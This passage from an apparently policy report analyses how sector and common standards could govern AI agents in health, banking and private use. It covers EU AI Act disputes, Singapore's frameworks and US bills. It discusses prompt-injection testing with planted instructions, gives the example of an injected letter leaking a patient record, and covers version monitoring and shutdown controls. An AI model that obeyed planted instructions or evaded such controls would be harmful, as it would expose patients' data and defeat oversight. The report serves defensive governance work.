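The device industry used much the same argument as the machinery industry. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer. Its maker already has to prove that the software works clinically and monitor its safety after release, so a separate AI procedure would add no "meaningful patient safety check". The association also cites AI-enabled glucose monitors, and argues that the risk to the patient cannot be separated from the device.

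This argument is fairly convincing for software that reads a slide and reports what it finds, because its most serious errors are clinical ones that a device assessor knows how to look for. The argument is weaker for an agent that reads messages and uses tools. A clinical study could show that the insulin agent recommends good doses without showing what happens when someone plants an instruction in a message. A good device assessor would test for that, but the AI Act requires the manufacturer to address such attacks whether or not the assessor thinks of them.

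Health Action International warned that under Parliament's amendments, medical AI would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the safeguards that come with it. The group also rejected the proposed remedy of copying the AI Act's requirements into device law. MedTech Europe, however, said Parliament had chosen not to delete or weaken the requirements for medical devices.

The two descriptions differ so much partly because the effect of Section B depends on rules written later. Moving a product there removes most of the Act's direct requirements, and patients get equivalent protection only if the EU writes it into the sector's law properly and on time. The machinery deal reduces this risk by setting a fixed deadline and listing the provisions to copy. Moving medical devices without similar conditions would justify much of Health Action International's concern.

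Testing bodies also want devices to stay under the Act. TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (September 2026) warned that the device reform could become a "Sektor-Exit", taking a whole sector out of the AI Act while attention was on other parts of the reform. The association represents German inspection and testing companies, which earn money from the independent checks it wants to keep. Its warning deserves the same caution as DIGITALEUROPE's claimed savings, although its members know from experience what manufacturers miss.

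Neither arrangement has started for AI in machinery or medical devices, so there are no safety results yet to support either side of this dispute. Even after August 2028, comparing accident rates for robots and insulin apps would help little in judging the two legal approaches, because the products harm people in different ways and at different rates.

### The reform that could reopen the question

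The Commission's proposed device reform could still give the industry what it failed to get in May. The proposal would make device law the primary framework for AI in medical devices, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). The law firm expected the reform to be the main forum for settling how device law and the AI Act fit together, and MedTech Europe calls it the "critical vehicle" for concerns that the omnibus left unresolved.

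The medical technology industry is large enough to get lawmakers' attention. The European Commission counts more than 38,000 companies in Europe, with over 930,000 employees. About 90% of the companies are small or medium-sized, slightly below the 95% that DIGITALEUROPE claims.

Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026. It largely kept the Commission's proposal, with some changes, according to *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The committee also seems to have kept some relief from the AI Act, since TÜV-Verband warned the same day that exemptions from the Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text. In the omnibus negotiation, the Council insisted on parallel requirements but accepted a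 sector approach for machinery.

The insulin agent's maker has to design its logs and supplier contracts before August 2028 without knowing which law will govern them. The Commission must decide by August 2027 which AI Act duties to limit for products in Section A, while the reform could exempt medical devices from most of those duties. The maker's safest choice is to prepare for the AI Act's requirements, because device law would probably have to include similar ones if devices moved to sector rules.

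## How could common and sector standards be combined for one agent?

The office agent is a harder case than the insulin agent or the warehouse robot because its maker sells it to a hospital, a bank and private users. The maker builds the agent on a model from another company, the developer.

### Which parts should be common?

Each requirement for this agent has a method, a limit and some form of enforcement. For prompt injection, the method might be to test the agent on files with planted instructions, and the limit would be the share of those instructions it may obey. Enforcement means someone checks the result and can act on a failure. Each part can be common to all sectors or specific to one.

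The allocation below is this report's own analysis, and no standards body has adopted it. "Common" enforcement means enforcement by a single AI authority across all sectors.

| Requirement | Method | Limit | Enforcement | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Common | Common | Common | Hospitals and banks need to recognise the same proof of who an agent is |
| Permissions | Common | Sectoral | Sectoral | Anyone can list what an agent can access, but the sector knows which access is dangerous |
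| Logging | Common | Sectoral | Sectoral | One format lets investigators match entries, but some harms take longer to appear |
| Resistance to prompt injection | Common | Common minimum, which sectors can tighten | Common | The same attack can work in both places, and few people can test for it |
| Human approval | Common | Sectoral | Sectoral | Approval can work the same way everywhere, but the actions that need it differ |
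| Error limits | Common statistics, sector test cases | Sectoral | Sectoral | It takes a clinician to spot a wrong dose and a loan officer to spot a wrong income |
| Change control | Common | Sectoral | Both | One company makes the change, and every sector has to live with it |
| Incident reporting | Common | Sectoral | Both | Sectors judge severity differently, but one flaw can cause incidents in several |

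A common minimum makes sense for prompt injection because no employer wants an agent that obeys instructions planted by outsiders. Suppose the minimum standard allows the agent to obey 1% of planted instructions. By the 3/*n* rule, the maker can show that the agent meets this limit with 300 tests and no failures. If the health profile allows only 0.1% for agents that can edit medication lists, the maker needs 3,000 tests with no failures. It can run these tests once and give the result to every customer. But the result covers only the attacks in the test set, so Bisconti and Galisai want standards to require regular updates to shared libraries of realistic threats.

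Enforcement is harder to allocate. Sector regulators have the most influence over hospitals and banks, and the least over the companies that supply them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, a survey that excludes the US and China, has evidence of both. None of the five financial-sector documents it covers creates a statutory duty, yet it classes 15 of their 21 provisions as enforceable. Supervisors are likely to question a bank that ignores their guidance, even if the guidance creates no statutory duty.

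Only 25 of the 97 provisions in sector documents apply to AI providers. Four of those call for an evaluation of the model, and none of the four is enforceable. A bank supervisor can therefore ask a bank why it accepted a new model, but usually cannot make the developer explain what changed. This is the main reason for a common authority to check the agent's maker and the model's developer, while sector regulators check how hospitals and banks use the agent.

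### When the model changes overnight

Suppose the developer replaces the model without warning. Bisconti and Galisai want every log to record which version of a model was running. Conventional software around the agent could use this information to make the agent read-only whenever the version changes. The agent could still summarise letters and loan files, but it could not change a record, send a message or draft a payment until the new version passed its tests.

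This works only if the developer gives every version a new name, so the common change-control rule has to require that. As a backup, the maker could run a few tasks with known answers every hour and check for sudden changes in the results.

The tests would then divide as follows:

| Test | Run once by the maker | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Login and identity | Yes | No |
| Logs match what the agent did | Yes | No |
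| Recovery from tool errors | Yes | No |
| Planted instructions | Yes | A short check with each sector's own tools |
| Doses, appointments and access to patient records | No | Once for health care |
| Incomes, account changes and payments | No | Once for banking |
| Permissions and approval settings | No | At each hospital and bank |

With 50 copies of the agent running at once and one minute per test, the maker could finish 3,000 tests with planted instructions in an hour. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards require providers to supply a packaged test environment, so that customers and other outsiders can rerun the tests instead of taking the result on trust.

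The sector tests need more preparation. Suppose the old model mishandled 1% of referral letters and the new one mishandles 2%. A tester needs about 2,300 letters for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the usual 5% significance level. A clinic that receives 50 letters a day would take more than six weeks to collect that many, and by then the developer might be about to replace the model again.

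A health body could instead keep one set of letters with known answers and use it to test each new version of the agent for all hospitals. Each hospital would then check only its own settings. The health body would have to keep the letters secret so that the maker could not tune the agent to them. It would also have to replace them as real letters changed. The tests could still miss problems at a hospital whose letters are unusual, for example because many are handwritten.

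The common and sector results may conflict. The new model might resist planted instructions better but misread more doses. The bank could switch to it immediately. The hospital would prefer the old model, but the developer may no longer offer it, and attackers may already know its weaknesses. If the old model is still available, the hospital might keep it and block all messages to outside addresses. A health regulator needs both the common security results and its own clinical results to judge that choice.

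Several parties should be able to stop the agent. A nurse can cancel her own task, the hospital can switch off its own agent, and the maker can switch it off for every customer. If the agent fails the dose tests, the health regulator could order hospitals to stop using it while banks continue to use it. If the agent obeys too many planted instructions, the AI authority could order the maker to stop it everywhere. In either case, the agent should restart only after passing the test it failed.

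Stopping the agent can also cause harm. If a hospital receives 2,000 referral letters a day and a clerk needs three minutes for each, a one-day stop creates 100 hours of clerical work. A hospital with no plan for working without the agent would be tempted to ignore the order to stop it, so the health profile should require such a plan.

If the health body catches the dose problem before the agent harms anyone, the bank's supervisor may never hear about it. The survey found no binding duty to report near misses in any of its twenty jurisdictions. South Korea's guidance for financial firms comes closest, since it treats a concern that an incident may happen as enough reason to tell the supervisor.

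### An agent that crosses sectors

A patient's private agent might receive a hospital bill, check it against the treatment record, claim part of it from an insurer and pay the rest from a bank account. This single task involves three regulated sectors.

One remedy is to apply the rules of whichever system the agent is using at each step. The health profile would apply when the agent reads the treatment record, and the banking profile when it makes the payment. Restrictions would also have to stay attached to the information as it moves between systems. Other software could read a common label on the diagnosis showing that the insurer may see it but the bank may not.

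Labels work well for files and database fields, but a language model can mix information from several sources into one sentence. If the agent writes "second chemotherapy session" as the payment reference, the bank learns the diagnosis even though every step followed its own sector's rules. Software could treat everything the agent writes after reading the record as confidential, but it would then block many harmless payments. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends mapping how untrusted data moves through a system of agents. A similar map could show where confidential data might leak, though someone would have to update it whenever the agent gained a new tool.

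The bank also needs to know whose agent it is dealing with. *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (Goh, 2026) reports that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) plans a common "know your agent" protocol for financial institutions. A bank would use it to establish who the agent is, whom it represents, what it may do, and how reliable it is. The bank could then decide what to allow and give the agent a separate secure channel. Until such safeguards exist, MAS managing director Chia Der Jiun advises consumers not to give agents their banking passwords.

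MAS is developing an identity method inside one sector, although identity is the easiest requirement to make common. MAS has good reason not to wait, because some payment companies already offer connections for agents. But if Singapore's health ministry designed its own protocol, the patient's agent would need both the health and the financial one. MAS could reduce that risk by using the general login standards that NIST is testing and adding only the financial details, such as payment limits.

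Chia also asked who is responsible when an agent makes a wrong transaction or goes beyond its instructions. A protocol can help show what the customer authorised, but it takes a contract or a law to settle who should bear the loss.

### A use in no regulated sector

An agent that manages a private inbox has no sector profile. The common standard could include a default profile for such uses, with preset limits. For example, the agent might have to keep deleted messages for 30 days, and ask before it pays more than $50 or writes to a new address. The owner could choose stricter limits. IMDA likewise suggests letting users set their own approval thresholds for purchases.

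A consumer protection authority could enforce the default profile against the maker. But it would depend heavily on complaints from owners, who may not know that the agent deleted a message or revealed an address. The authority would have even less influence over someone who downloads a free model and builds an agent at home.

Email providers are better placed to check, since every agent that manages an inbox has to connect to one. They could refuse any agent that lacks a proper identity or does not follow the default profile. But some email providers also sell agents and could use the rule to keep out competitors, so a common authority would have to decide which reasons for refusing an agent are legitimate.

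### A developer who does not know the final use

Some companies sell a platform on which customers build their own agents. One example is AgentSea, which is available to everyone who works in Singapore's public health care. Synapxe's *Singapore Empowers Public Healthcare Professionals with Sector-Wide Agentic AI Platform* explains that staff with little or no technical expertise can build an agent by describing it in ordinary language, then share it with colleagues. These agents can summarise clinical records, review purchases or draw up staff rosters. Even these three uses carry very different risks, and a platform's developer cannot foresee every agent that thousands of users will build.

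The developer could release the platform with its riskier tools switched off. Anyone who wanted to connect an agent to medication lists would then need approval from the hospital, which would apply the health profile before giving it. Bisconti and Galisai add a useful piece of evidence, a published statement of which functions and interactions the provider has and has not tested. A hospital could see from this that the provider had not tested the platform on doses.

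This remedy fails when an agent is put to a riskier use without being given a new tool. A nurse might build an agent to draw up the ward's roster, then ask it to decide which patients need a specialist nurse. The agent still reads the same records, but it is now making a clinical judgement. A hospital could search its agents' instructions for clinical tasks, though the search would miss some and flag many harmless instructions.

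The remedy also leaves much of the testing to hospitals, which may know less about agents than the developer does. IMDA advises organisations to use contracts to assign responsibility for security and performance. It also advises them to check that a product offers narrow permissions and records of tool calls, and to limit what the agent can access if it does not. A large hospital group could negotiate such terms, but a small clinic would probably have to accept the developer's usual contract. A common standard should therefore require developers to provide narrow permissions and records of tool calls.

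### Two authorities and no inspector

Suppose an instruction in a referral letter makes the office agent send a patient's record to a stranger. The health regulator and the AI authority may each have left that risk to the other.

Governments could prevent this with a public register that names one lead authority for each requirement in each sector. The AI authority would lead on prompt injection and the health regulator on permissions. If no sector regulator claimed a requirement within, say, 90 days, it would fall to the AI authority.

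This default works only if the AI authority has the power to act, and few AI authorities do. The survey identified 144 public bodies with a role in governing AI. Of the 31 created specifically for AI, only four have enforcement powers, and one of those is only proposed, in a Kenyan bill. Naming a body without enforcement powers as the lead would fill a gap in the register without giving anyone the power to inspect the agent. A register can also make other authorities less careful, because they can say the lead is responsible.

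Every incident-reporting duty the survey found requires an organisation to report on its own model, service or operations, and no public body is responsible for combining reports from different providers. There may therefore be nobody to connect the hospital's leaked record with a misdirected payment at the bank.

If sector regulators sent a copy of every incident report to the AI authority, it could look for patterns across them. But a hospital may not be allowed to share patient details, and without them the authority may not be able to tell what the agent did wrong. A common set of fields, such as the model version, the tool and the suspected cause, would let the authority compare many incidents without identifying the patients.

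### How governments divide the work

Governments have mostly written horizontal documents. The survey covers 101 instruments on general-purpose AI from twenty jurisdictions, up to 30 July 2026. Of these, 25 govern a single sector, and ten of the jurisdictions have no single-sector instruments.

Those ten governments may not have rejected the sectoral approach. Three of them, Chile, Nigeria and Switzerland, have only one instrument each in the survey, and Chile's and Nigeria's are unpassed bills. The survey also leaves out older sector laws that do not address general-purpose AI specifically, so it understates how much sector regulation an agent could face.

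The survey found 21 provisions for financial services across five jurisdictions, but only eight for health, all from Singapore. A hospital in any of the other 19 jurisdictions that wanted limits for its office agent would have no health-specific provisions on general-purpose AI to draw on.

Singapore comes closest to a layered system. Its common layer is IMDA's framework, which covers agents in any organisation. The framework recommends giving each agent its own identity and the minimum necessary access, requiring human approval before irreversible actions, testing agents before release, and being able to take them offline when they malfunction. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a May update added case studies and covered multi-agent systems and third-party agents.

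MAS added guidelines for the financial sector in October, having proposed them in 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the oversight requirements start in October 2027 and the controls over an AI system's life cycle in October 2028. Firms are answerable for AI that other companies develop or operate, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). A bank in Singapore therefore could not excuse a wrong payment by blaming the developer's overnight update, but being accountable does not by itself entitle the bank to advance notice of the update.

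Health care has its own guidelines, which the ministry recently updated. In *Speech by Mr Tan Kiat How, Senior Minister of State* (2026), Tan Kiat How, who serves in both the health and digital ministries, said that AI with more freedom to act needs stronger safeguards. Chia said much the same about finance. Since both sectors start from this principle, a common standard could define the levels of autonomy and let each sector choose the safeguards for each level.

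However, Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that following the common layer is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. IMDA tells organisations to consider how much error their field tolerates and to decide for themselves whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but it sets no error limits. The finance guidelines may not fill that gap soon, because MAS plans to ask firms in 2027 what further guidance on agents they would find useful (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*).

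The United Kingdom relies mainly on existing regulators. The survey lists sixteen British instruments, none of them a general AI law. Only two are binding, and each of those covers a single sector. This approach works best for the office agent when it is used at a bank, which already has a regulator. When the agent works in a private inbox, it is more likely to fall into the regulatory gaps that the Ada Lovelace Institute found.

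Britain's AI Security Institute has skilled testers and could run the common tests for every sector, but it is not a regulator and cannot order a maker to withdraw an agent. Regulators would have to agree to accept its results and act on them. That would cost less than creating a new regulator, but it would still leave nobody to act for the private user.

In the United States, members of Congress have proposed a strong common authority for AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so a company could still face different rules in different states.

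The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in July with four cosponsors from both parties, as *Congress moves at tech pace* describes, and Trahan has since revised it. The stricter MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Its effect on the office agent would depend largely on whether an overnight update counts as a release. Counting it as one would give the hospital and bank time to prepare but could delay an urgent security fix. Otherwise, a developer could make large changes through a series of small updates.

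These proposals would fill a gap left by Singapore and Britain, because the new regulator could act directly against a model's developer. But they target advanced models, and an agent built on a less advanced model can still delete a patient's record. A regulator of frontier models would also have little basis for deciding how many referral letters a hospital's agent may lose. Health and banking agencies would still have to set such limits in their own sectors.
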